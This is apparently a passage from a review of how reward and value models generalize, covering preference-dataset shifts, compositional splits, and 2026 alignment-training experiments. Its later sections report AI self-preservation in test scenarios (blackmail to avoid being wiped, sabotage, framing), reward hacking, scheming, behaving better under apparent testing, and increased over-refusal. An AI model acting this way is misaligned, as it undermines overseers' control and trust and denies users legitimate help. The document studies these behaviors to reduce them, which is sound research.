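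The Llama students also had to choose the best of four UltraFeedback responses. Without ANCHOR, the student trained on UltraFeedback chose correctly 54 percent of the time, while those trained on the other two datasets did so 44 to 45 percent of the time. ANCHOR improved all three by 1 to 4 percentage points, but most of the gap remained.

### Familiar subjects, different preferences

Most preference datasets treat one response as better for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adjust when users want different things. It started from existing prompts on chat, writing, reasoning and safety, such as a request to explain armed robbery. Language models wrote four responses to each prompt that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For every response, a language model wrote a new prompt that should make that response the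 best of the four. One new prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents, and another asks how to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

The benchmark has 1,097 such sets. The reward model receives a prompt with its four responses and must score the matching response highest, so random guessing would average 25 percent. A model that always ranked the four responses in the same order would also score exactly 25 percent, because its top choice is correct for only one of the four original prompts. A model can score higher only by taking the prompt into account.

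Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations, several of which used the same language model with different scoring methods. A general assistant with 235 billion parameters, which ranked all four responses at once, had the best score, 49.27 percent. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a dedicated reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 49.16 percent. It gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a request in 58 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for the assistant. Part of that difference may be due to response order, because the researchers shuffled the responses before showing them to the assistant.

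RMGAP tests a change in users' preferences rather than a change of subject. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons learns what the judges preferred on average, which can be wrong for a particular user even on a subject well covered in its training data. Each RMGAP prompt contains at least a hint of what the user wants, so a model could in principle get every case right. If two groups disagreed and nothing in the prompt showed which group was asking, no single set of scores could satisfy both.

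The preferences in RMGAP concern style, so the results give little evidence of how reward models would handle disagreement over whether past drinking should count against a transplant patient. Language models also wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, while people inspected 20 percent of the sets, so some of the reward models' apparent errors may be defensible choices.

### New prompts for old subjects

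The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 46.6 percent on RMGAP but averaged 84.1 percent on RewardBench 2, the benchmark from Malik and colleagues. Like RMGAP, RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can pick the one correct response out of four. The two tests differ in many other ways, but the gap suggests that such models are much better at recognizing a bad response than at recognizing which of several good ones suits a particular request.

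RewardBench 2 aims for another kind of novelty, using prompts that don't appear in the tests developers use to evaluate finished assistants. Earlier benchmarks took many of their prompts from those tests, so a reward model's benchmark score might predict the assistant's results partly because the same questions appear in both. Malik and colleagues took about 70 percent of their 1,865 prompts from unreleased queries that people had sent to chat assistants and agreed to share. They compared all the prompts with twenty widely used evaluations and made sure that none overlapped.

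Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The drop can't be attributed to the unseen prompts alone, because the new benchmark also has harder tasks and offers four responses instead of two. New questions about a familiar subject, such as calculus, don't test a new domain, so RewardBench 2 is closer to an ordinary held-out split than to a withheld domain. Comparing the benchmark with other evaluations also doesn't rule out contamination, since a reward model's training data may contain similar prompts.

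Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, and the models' benchmark scores predicted the results well (a correlation of 0.87). But when the researchers used 17 reward models to train an assistant by RLHF, some with high scores produced clearly worse assistants than others with lower scores. This happened when the reward model was built from a different base model than the assistant, or had learned from different prompts than those used in the RLHF training, neither of which the benchmark score reflects.

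### What else changes with the dataset

A reward model may perform worse on a new dataset for reasons other than a failure of its values to transfer, because the topics, response style and annotators all change at once. The average prompt in HelpSteer3 is 565 tokens long and the average preferred response 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic's annotators chose the better of two responses, while several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, and GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues call this combination a compound shift and say that their experiments cannot separate its parts.

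As with the hip cases, testers cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model failed or the judges' standard changed. If the target annotators disagreed with the source annotators on 15 percent of pairs, a model that had learned the source standard perfectly would score 85 percent. If the two groups agreed on every pair, a model would get the same score by ranking 15 percent of the pairs incorrectly because the responses were unusually short.

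In one experiment, Clymer and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and tested it on arguments from the internet forum Reddit, where the "better" comment was the one with more upvotes. This changed the standard for a better answer as well as the subject. An undergraduate who judged a sample of 23 pairs of comments agreed with the upvotes on only 14. A model that had learned to value correct reasoning might therefore do badly on this test even if its judgment was sound.

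Comparing the model with one trained on the target dataset, as in the last row of the earlier table, accounts for the target's difficulty. It does not remove the confound, because the second model may have learned the target annotators' habits and any accidental cues in their data. Clymer and colleagues found this problem in their tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Certain prompts perfectly predicted the correct answer, so a model trained on that data could succeed by recognizing the prompts. They built cleaned versions of such datasets to make the comparison fairer.

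Le and colleagues' harmlessness results show how misleading the accuracies can be. These are for the strong Llama model trained on correct labels.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.54 | 92.64 | 90.24 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.88 | 89.28 | 81.19 |
| RAIL | 70.23 | 96.48 | 91.06 |

The model trained on RAIL did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than on RAIL itself, and it beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by 7 points on that test. If PKU-SafeRLHF is an easy test, that could explain the first result but not the second, whose cause is unclear. The same thing happened with Qwen, and models trained on Anthropic Harmless also did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than models trained on it. These cases lower the average shortfall, which is 5.22 points with them included. Calculated from the published accuracies, the shortfall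 is 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness, and the harmlessness figure rises to 5.9 if PKU-SafeRLHF is excluded as a test set.

Good transfer can also be misleading if the datasets share a shortcut. The preferred response is the longer one in only 38 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 34 percent of RAIL pairs, so a model that had learned little more than to favor short, cautious replies would keep some of its accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

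Changing one thing at a time gives clearer results. Some of Clymer and colleagues' shifts keep the subject, such as US history, and change only the setting, from a textbook to a work of fiction. Zhou and Li keep the four responses and change only the request. For existing datasets, researchers could ask each group of annotators to judge a sample of the other group's pairs. The strong Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 agreed with Anthropic's labels on 61 percent of pairs. If HelpSteer3's annotators agreed with those labels on only 65 percent, most of the shortfall would come from differences between the annotators, and better training on HelpSteer3 could do little to reduce it.

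## Experiments with withheld combinations of familiar features

A combination split changes only which familiar features occur together, whereas a switch between preference datasets changes other things too. A value model that rates each feature correctly can still get a new combination wrong, because one feature can change the moral significance of another.

### When features interact

Suppose people rate four situations from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good), and a model trains on the first three. The ratings are invented.

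| | Ordinary conversation | Game that permits bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest statement | 80 | 80 |
| Lie | 30 | withheld |

An additive model gives each feature a fixed number of points, regardless of which other features are present. Here it starts from 80, subtracts 50 for a lie and adds nothing for the game, so it predicts 30 for a bluff. People might rate the bluff 78, because the players have accepted deception as part of the game.

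Capturing this takes an interaction term, which counts only when both features are present. With *l* = 1 for a lie and *g* = 1 for the game, the rating becomes

$$v(l,g) = 80 - 50\,l + 0\,g + \gamma\, l g$$

and γ has to be 48 to produce 78. But in all three training cases *l* or *g* is zero, so γ never affects a prediction there. Models with γ at 48, 0 or −20 fit the training ratings equally well. Anyone who predicts 78 is relying on something outside the table, such as knowing how games work. A test on withheld combinations therefore partly measures what the model had learned before it saw the ratings.

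### How much a test suite can cover

Ten yes-or-no features give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. There are 45 ways to choose two features and four ways to set them, which makes 180 feature-value pairs. There are 120 ways to choose three features and eight ways to set them, which makes 960 triples. A single scenario contains 45 of the pairs and 120 of the triples. Six well-chosen scenarios can include every pair, but they contain at most 720 triples, so at least 240 never appear.

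A missing triple can matter. Add a third feature to the example, that the listener is a small child. Suppose people rate a lie to a child in ordinary conversation at 30 and an honest statement to a child in the game at 80. A model with all the two-way interactions, trained on every case except a bluff against a child, then predicts

$$(78 + 30 + 80) - (30 + 80 + 80) + 80 = 78$$

where the first bracket holds the cases with two features present, the second those with one, and the last number is the case with none. People might say 40, because a small child can't meaningfully agree to such rules. The model has seen every pair and would still approve of deceiving the child.

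Fitting a model takes fewer ratings if complicated interactions are rare. A model of ten features that includes every interaction up to three-way has 176 coefficients, so a few hundred well-chosen ratings could determine them. But nobody can tell from those ratings alone that the four-way interactions are negligible.

### Building the splits

The methods for withholding combinations come mostly from language research. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump left twice", each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models, from scratch. When the commands were divided at random between training and testing, the best network got 99.8 percent of the test commands right. They then trained networks on the single command "jump" and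 every command that used the other verbs, and tested them on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The best network got 1.2 percent right.

The same procedure with "turn left" gave about 90 percent. The difference was that the networks had seen the action for turning left in many contexts, because it also occurs in commands like "walk left". Only the command "turn left" had been limited to appearing alone. A withheld moral combination can leak into training in the same way, for instance if it is bluffing at cards and the training scenarios include feints in football.

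Accuracy improved gradually with more examples, whereas a network that had learned the rule would have needed hardly any. After training on 8 different "jump" combinations, a network got 38 percent of the others right, and after 32 it got 88 percent.

Another SCAN split, described in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021), is closer to the bluffing example. The training commands include the modifiers "around" and "right", but never together, and the test commands all combine them.

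Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced such hand-picked combinations with a general measure. They call the basic elements atoms and the ways of putting them together compounds. A good split gives the atoms similar frequencies in training and test, and the compounds very different ones. If *p* is an element's share of the training set and *q* its share of the test set, the two divergences are

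$$D_A = 1 - \sum_{\text{atoms}} p^{0.5} q^{0.5} \qquad D_C = 1 - \sum_{\text{compounds}} p^{0.1} q^{0.9}$$

Both measures run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. With an exponent of 0.1, a compound counts heavily toward the overlap even if it is rare in training. For example, a compound that makes up 20 percent of the test set but only 1 percent of the training set adds 0.15 to the overlap, compared with 0.20 if it made up 20 percent of both.

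The bluffing table does badly by this standard. Its only test case is a lie in a game, so lies and games are far more common in the test than in training, and the atom divergence is 0.42. A low score might just mean that the model is bad at judging lies. A larger grid avoids this problem. With four acts and four settings, testers can withhold four of the 16 cells so that each act and each setting loses exactly one cell. The atom divergence is then 0, and the compound divergence is 1 if only pairs of act and setting count as compounds.

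Keysers and colleagues built their own dataset, CFQ, by using explicit rules to generate 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. An algorithm added questions one at a time to the training or test set, choosing each to keep atom and compound divergence near their targets. The resulting splits had an atom divergence of 0.02 and compound divergences of about 0.7. Three types of network scored 97 to 99 percent on a random split but only 15 to 19 percent on these splits, despite training on about 96,000 questions. Across splits, compound divergence explained over 80 percent of the variation in accuracy.

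Keysers and colleagues also recommend tuning a model's settings on a random split. Tuning on withheld combinations like those in the test would reveal what kind of novelty the test contains.

Human-written scenarios aren't generated by rules that can be recorded, so someone has to label their features before the method can be applied. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts the method to data that wasn't generated by a grammar. It requires every atom, or basic element, to appear in the training set at least once, then swaps examples between the training and test sets to increase the compound divergence, which measures how differently the two sets combine atoms.

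The low scores on these benchmarks are out of date. In 2022, *Least-to-Most Prompting*, by Denny Zhou and colleagues, reported that a pretrained language model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on every SCAN split when it was given 14 worked examples and solved each command in steps.

Language and morality also differ in a way that better models do not change. Keysers and colleagues designed their rules to work the same way in every context, with no "if-then-else", so the correct answer to a new question follows from the rules. Many moral rules have exceptions that depend on context, as the bluff shows, and in those cases the separate features don't guarantee the answer. Researchers who study moral judgment can split their data the same way, but they still have to ask people about every withheld combination.

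### What the Moral Machine dilemmas show

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analyzed 15.2 million of its decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their additive model gives each of 20 character types, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, a fixed value. It adds up the values on each side and subtracts penalties if saving that side requires the car to swerve or if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6 percent of held-out decisions. A neural network that could combine the same information in any way predicted 76.8 percent. The additive model matched the network's accuracy after the researchers added features describing what distinguished the two groups, such as age or species, and interactions of up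 to three features.

The additive model was badly wrong on particular combinations, even though the gain from including interactions was only 1.2 points. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier analysis by the same three researchers, gives an example. A car will hit a pregnant woman crossing illegally unless it swerves into a cat crossing legally. People saved the woman 78 percent of the time. The additive model predicted 41 percent, because the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. The neural network predicted 80 percent.

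Participants generally put humans before animals, but less so when the human was a criminal. Another effect cannot be produced by adding up the characters' values. Suppose the choice is between a girl and an old woman, and the same adult woman then joins both sides. Her value cancels out, so the additive prediction stays the same. But when the girl was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save her side once the adult was with her, perhaps because they blamed the adult. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on new participants, and three of the four differences they had predicted were statistically significant.

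Both papers use random 80/20 splits, so decisions about the same dilemma could appear in both the training and test sets. The neural network's success shows that a flexible model can learn interactions from plenty of examples. The network overtook the additive models only with datasets of around 100,000 decisions. The results do not show how it would judge a combination it had never seen.

Systems built on this kind of data will still give an answer for any combination of features. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people to choose among any finite set of alternatives. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows which alternative the actual voters would have chosen collectively, so part of the system cannot be checked against real data.

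### Early tests with language models

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgments and tested it on situations that they varied one phrase at a time. Delphi labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. It also labeled exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong, so it had not simply learned to label anything that saves a child as acceptable. But users soon found that it labeled genocide as acceptable if the genocide made everybody happy. Hand-picked examples like these can show that a model is capable of both good and bad answers, but not how often it gives each.

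MoralExceptQA, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced in 2022, contains 148 short stories about when breaking a rule is justified. The stories involve three rules, such as not cutting in line, and vary the circumstances that might excuse breaking them. Leading a model through questions about the rule's purpose and who would be better or worse off produced an F1 score 6.2 points above the best earlier result. F1 penalizes both missed and false exceptions. The researchers prompted existing models, so they did not deliberately withhold any combination of features from training, and those models are long out of date.

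### What newer models do

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two people was morally better. In the first round, each person had done one of 229 acts. In the second, each had done one of 160 combinations of two acts. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, using the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses, and checked whether the ratings of two acts added up to the rating of a person who had done both.

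The profile ratings were roughly additive, and the sum for the two acts explained 73 percent of their variation. This is weaker support for addition than it seems, because almost any rule that takes both acts into account would fit well. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared profiles with nearly equal sums. People who combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong rated 35 points higher than people with two minor virtues, and all ten models showed this preference. A 35-point advantage corresponds to winning a direct comparison about 55 percent of the time.

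The deviation is not necessarily a mistake, because there was no clear human standard to judge the models against. On five comparisons of this kind, 25 human participants chose the models' favorite only 62 percent of the time, and the uncertainty range includes an even split. The models were more uniform than people, all favoring the same profile in each comparison, which would be a concern if many users relied on them.

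These profiles also pose an easier problem than the bluff. Returning a wallet is still a good deed if the same person later punches a friend, whereas a game changes the moral significance of a false statement. We therefore can't assume that the 73 percent applies to features that modify each other.

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) studied context more directly by asking 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about six kinds of action in 50 situations each. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who approaches his barn late at night. For each kind of action, their system learns separate weights for yes-or-no features of the situation, such as whether there was an armed attacker. It matched the majority verdict about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for three open language models prompted directly. They used cross-validation,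 in which every scenario takes a turn in the test set, and did not withhold chosen combinations of features. Because the system learns each kind of action separately, the study also does not test the hardest question, whether a model can apply what it learned about a context to an action that was never paired with that context in training.

In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on videos of robot arms and withheld three tasks. Pressing a button mostly requires reaching the right place, while opening a drawer or a door requires reaching an object and then manipulating it. Given two moments from a task, the best model picked the more advanced one 76 percent of the time for the button, 67 percent for the drawer and 65 percent for the door. Its scores for whole expert performances correlated strongly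 with progress on the button (0.95) and the drawer (0.90), but hardly at all on the door (0.07). Composition alone doesn't explain the door result, since the drawer task also combines reaching and manipulation.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a value model on moral judgments while withholding chosen combinations of features. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes a way to compare a model's internal representation of a dilemma with its representations of the two conflicting moral concerns. This comparison examines how the model encodes a combination, but doesn't test whether the model judges that combination well. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, withheld whole actions rather than chosen combinations.

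A proper experiment could use the grid of acts and settings described earlier. People would rate every cell, and the researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on the training cells and another on all of them. The second copy would show whether the model can learn the withheld judgments at all. Scoring should focus on cells where people's ratings differ from the additive prediction, since a purely additive model would get most of the others right. The researchers would also need to test whether the model recognizes each feature separately, because a model that fails on a bluff may not have recognized the statement as a lie. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025), models that classified situations by the moral concern involved did clearly worse on new situations than on their training data.

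### Whether pretrained models have already met the combinations

Poker manuals, etiquette columns and ethics textbooks all discuss bluffing, so a large language model's pretraining data almost certainly includes the combination in the empty cell of the first table. The same is probably true of most pairs of everyday moral features. This would explain why current models handle cases where an additive rule fails. For someone who wants advice about an ordinary situation, it hardly matters whether the model worked out the answer or learned it from text.

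Text covers large combinations of features much less well than small ones. A huge collection of text might include most of the 1,740 pairs and 32,480 triples of feature values that thirty yes-or-no features allow, but it could not include most of the more than one billion full combinations. How much that matters depends on how often four or more features together overturn a verdict. In the Moral Machine data, terms of up to three features matched the neural network's average accuracy, which is mildly reassuring. But those dilemmas cover a narrow range of situations, and their averages had already hidden large errors on particular combinations.

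A model may also have seen a combination in training without having seen a sound verdict on it. Zhang and colleagues found that the ten models tended to deviate from addition on the same profiles, with an average correlation of 0.57. The models could have learned this shared habit from similar pretraining text, or from similar fine-tuning.

Testers could be sure that a model had never seen a combination if they filtered it out of the pretraining data, but they would have to train that model from scratch. Inventing a feature is easier. In a small translation experiment, Lake and Baroni added a made-up adjective to the training data in the single sentence "I am daxy". The network translated only one of eight new sentences containing the word, but all eight with "tired", which it had seen in 80 constructions. A moral version might describe a fictional card game in which players may misreport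 their hands only on odd-numbered turns. A false report on turn four is cheating, and no existing text contains a judgment of that case. A model that judges both kinds of turn correctly has applied the rule instead of recalling an answer about this game. It may still have succeeded partly because the game resembles poker. Testers could find out how much the resemblance helps by making the invented practices less and less like familiar ones, as long as the human judges can still understand them.

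## Experiments with assistants trained on some scenario types and tested on others

Developers can train an assistant on one type of situation, such as giving advice, then test it in another, such as running a company's email account. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published experiments of this kind in 2026. Training on one type often improved behavior in others, but how much depended heavily on what the training responses contained and which tests the researchers used.

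### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its assistant Claude from blackmailing people. In one test, Claude handles a company's email and learns that an employee is about to wipe Claude and is having an affair. Claude can threaten to expose the affair. Two other tests offer a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. All three scenarios are fictional, and each gives Claude a strong goal and an unethical way to pursue it. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unethically 22 percent of the time, averaged across the three.

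The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. This lowered misconduct only to 15 percent, even though every transcript showed the right action in nearly the same situation.

They then regenerated the responses with extra instructions for the assistant, such as to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted those instructions before training. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of transcripts, but it reasoned more about its ethical obligations in the new set.

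| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses | 29 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training responses matter more than the actions. But their comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because the extra instructions probably also made the responses more deferential to humans. Deference alone would discourage an assistant from resisting a shutdown.

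### Training on advice instead

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant has nothing at stake. For example, a security architect for a power grid wants software to take larger defensive actions without waiting for human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold and suggests ways to make approvals faster. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations worked as well on the misconduct tests as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the tests.

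Claude drafted each dilemma in this dataset from a section of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Claude then revised the dilemma, answered it, and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Misconduct was 2 percent, within the margin of error, when the researchers skipped revising the dilemmas, and 19 percent when they skipped rewriting the answers. Advice with answers that had not been rewritten therefore hardly helped, and most of the improvement came from the content of the answers rather than the switch to a different type of scenario.

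The type of scenario may still have affected how far the improvement spread. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misconduct on Anthropic's held-out automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios similar to the tests, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

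A model with a low blackmail rate may therefore behave well in general, or it may only have learned to avoid a particular trap. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on scenarios close to the test because doing so removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem.

The advice conversations differ in form from the blackmail test, but the researchers made them with the same fault in mind. They first told Claude they were worried that a model would take extreme action to advance its own interests, then asked it for relevant principles. They also compared many datasets on the misconduct tests, so the best dataset's score on those tests is probably somewhat inflated. This problem gets worse when developers automate the search for higher scores.

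Some of Claude's misconduct depended on features that have little to do with values. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training used chats without tools. The team added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools to some of these chats, though the tools were never useful for the task. Models trained on the altered chats improved faster on the misconduct tests. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. An assistant may fail a conduct test because the situation looks unlike the ones where it learned to behave well, even if it would condemn the same act in a chat.

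Kutasov and colleagues caution that Claude Opus 4.5's 0 percent misconduct rate applies only to their current tests. They experimented mostly with small and mid-sized models. They also do not expect these methods to prevent reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training assigns scores) if the training itself encourages it.

### Rewarding good behavior in ordinary conversations

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) asks whether rewarding good behavior in realistic conversations improves an assistant more generally. The OpenAI researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote conversations to test these traits in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, the assistant has cited a clinical trial of turmeric for Crohn's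 disease that the user cannot find. A good response retracts the claim and explains what the evidence does support. Each conversation has its own grading criteria, which determine the reward.

These conversations made up 5 percent of the reinforcement learning data. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard data only. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607. Training covered all fifteen traits, so this comparison holds out conversations but not traits, much like an ordinary held-out split.

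Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested the trait-trained model on a broader set of 53 evaluations that other teams, inside and outside OpenAI, had built independently. These cover deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty gains and three losses were statistically significant, and the other 20 evaluations showed no clear difference.

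The reward seems to explain the improvement better than the subject matter of the conversations does. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten selected evaluations, whereas the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven.

### Withholding health, or everything except health

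In the clearest test of transfer between domains, the 5 percent consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with 14 significant gains, one significant loss and an average gain of 11.3 points. Some of the evaluations had little to do with medicine. One consisted of programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, and the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a general test of misaligned answers, the gain of 3.7 points could easily be due to chance.

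The researchers also did the reverse, removing all health and science conversations from the trait data. The resulting model still improved on ten evaluations of physical and mental health advice.

That model probably still trained on some health data, though. The other 95 percent of its training data was standard material, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say in their summary of the work that OpenAI uses health data throughout its models' training. The baseline had the same kind of standard data, so the comparison can still show what the trait data added. The health-only run suggests that rewarding honesty about medicine makes a model more honest about code, if the model has also learned about code in other ways.

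The evaluations may also overlap in what they measure. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that a test of deception and a test of cheating at programming could both depend on a general tendency toward honesty. In fact, they hypothesize that such tendencies exist and that training can strengthen them. Across 13 earlier OpenAI models, the average correlation between scores on different evaluations was only 0.107. The single combined score that best summarized the evaluations captured 28 percent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 percent when the researchers shuffled the data. This is evidence of a shared tendency, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. If the evaluations share a tendency, 44 successes are weaker evidence than 44 independent ones would be.

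### Refusals and prompts that look like tests

The trait-trained model also refused more often than the baseline. Its refusal rate was 23.9 percent versus 13.2 percent across the alignment evaluations, 2.7 percent versus 1.5 percent in everyday chats, and 40 percent versus 7 percent on a test of whether users become emotionally dependent on the assistant.

To exclude the effect of refusals, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on cases where both answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 are the trait tests themselves, where the gain averaged 0.199, leaving an average of 0.061 on the other 13. Scores barely changed on a test of scheming, where a model may secretly break rules (0.549 to 0.551), and on a test that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of deception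 (0.613 to 0.610).

These comparisons may understate the improvement because they leave out cases where refusing was the right response. But when a conduct score is used as evidence of values, it matters whether the model declined a harmful request or avoided a difficult task it could have done honestly.

Another possibility is that the model learned to behave well when a prompt looks like a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use prompts from real user traffic, which makes them harder to recognize. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average. The average gain on the other 37 must have been about 11.5 points. The difference could mean that the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, or that the two groups of evaluations measure different things. Jagadeesh and colleagues say they cannot rule out the first explanation as a contributing factor.

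The improvement held up when an instruction told the models to give bad medical guidance. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to give careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not just become less responsive to instructions.

### Identical examples, different values

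Developers can also teach a model about good conduct before they fine-tune it on examples. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model learns to predict documents the developers have chosen, such as articles explaining how an assistant should behave or stories about an AI that behaves well.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used this stage to show how little a set of preferences can reveal about the values behind it. They wrote two specifications, documents that describe a model's intended behavior, which gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One explained them by a general preference for affordable things, and the other by a preference for American things. They trained one copy of a small language model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies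 on the same cheese preferences.

The copies then applied different values to subjects outside the cheese data. The one that had read about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the one that had read about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Testing on held-out cheese comparisons couldn't have distinguished these values, because both lead to the same cheese preferences.

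Li and colleagues then tested whether their training could reduce misconduct. They midtrained models on documents about a specification that explained why an AI should not act unethically to preserve itself, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that showed good behavior. In the test, the models managed a company's email and discovered that the company might replace them. Misconduct fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. Fine-tuning that also taught the models to write out their reasoning, but used no documents, left misconduct at 48 and 14 percent.

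When the specification contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm in 20 percent of cases. Adding detailed subrules lowered this to 12 percent, and explaining the reasons for the rules lowered it to 2 percent.

### Why OpenAI's documents had little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on 340 million tokens about AIs that chose to behave well. They trained a second copy on the same number of tokens about AIs that chose to behave badly, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, programming and other questions, with no safety training.

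On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good examples scored best and the copy trained on bad examples scored worst, as expected. In more realistic chats, the difference mostly disappeared. Both copies scored at least as high as the copy trained without documents, and on one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. On tasks with opportunities to cheat or scheme, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

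Without the copy trained on bad examples as a control, the researchers might have credited the good examples with improvements that bad examples also produced. They suggest that both sets may have made the subject of AI misconduct more prominent to the model, making good behavior easier for it to learn later.

Anthropic's researchers also had language models write articles and stories that illustrate Claude's constitution, trained a model on these documents, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats.

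| Study | What the documents contained | Training afterward | Result outside the training scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discussion of rules and the reasons for them | Conversations showing good behavior | Misconduct fell from 68 to 5% and from 54 to 7% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussion of the constitution, and stories about good AIs | Ordinary chats | Blackmail fell from 65 to 19% |
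| OpenAI | Scenarios in which an AI chose well or badly | Mathematics, programming and other reasoning | Little consistent difference between good and bad examples |

The amount of text is unlikely to explain the disagreement. OpenAI's researchers suggest that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Li and colleagues got strong results with 41 million.

The training that followed the documents is a more promising explanation. Li and colleagues needed both documents and demonstrations, while OpenAI's researchers left out demonstrations to isolate the effect of the documents. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which adapts the method of Li and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash, likewise found that fine-tuning on chats was effective at instilling traits that carried over to unfamiliar situations. The missing demonstrations cannot be the whole explanation,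 because Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail even when followed only by training on ordinary chats.

The blackmail results are also less contradictory than they seem. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good examples did better than its bad ones, and both did much better than no documents. The two companies' findings disagree perhaps partly because Anthropic focused on this kind of test, while OpenAI's researchers used many others.

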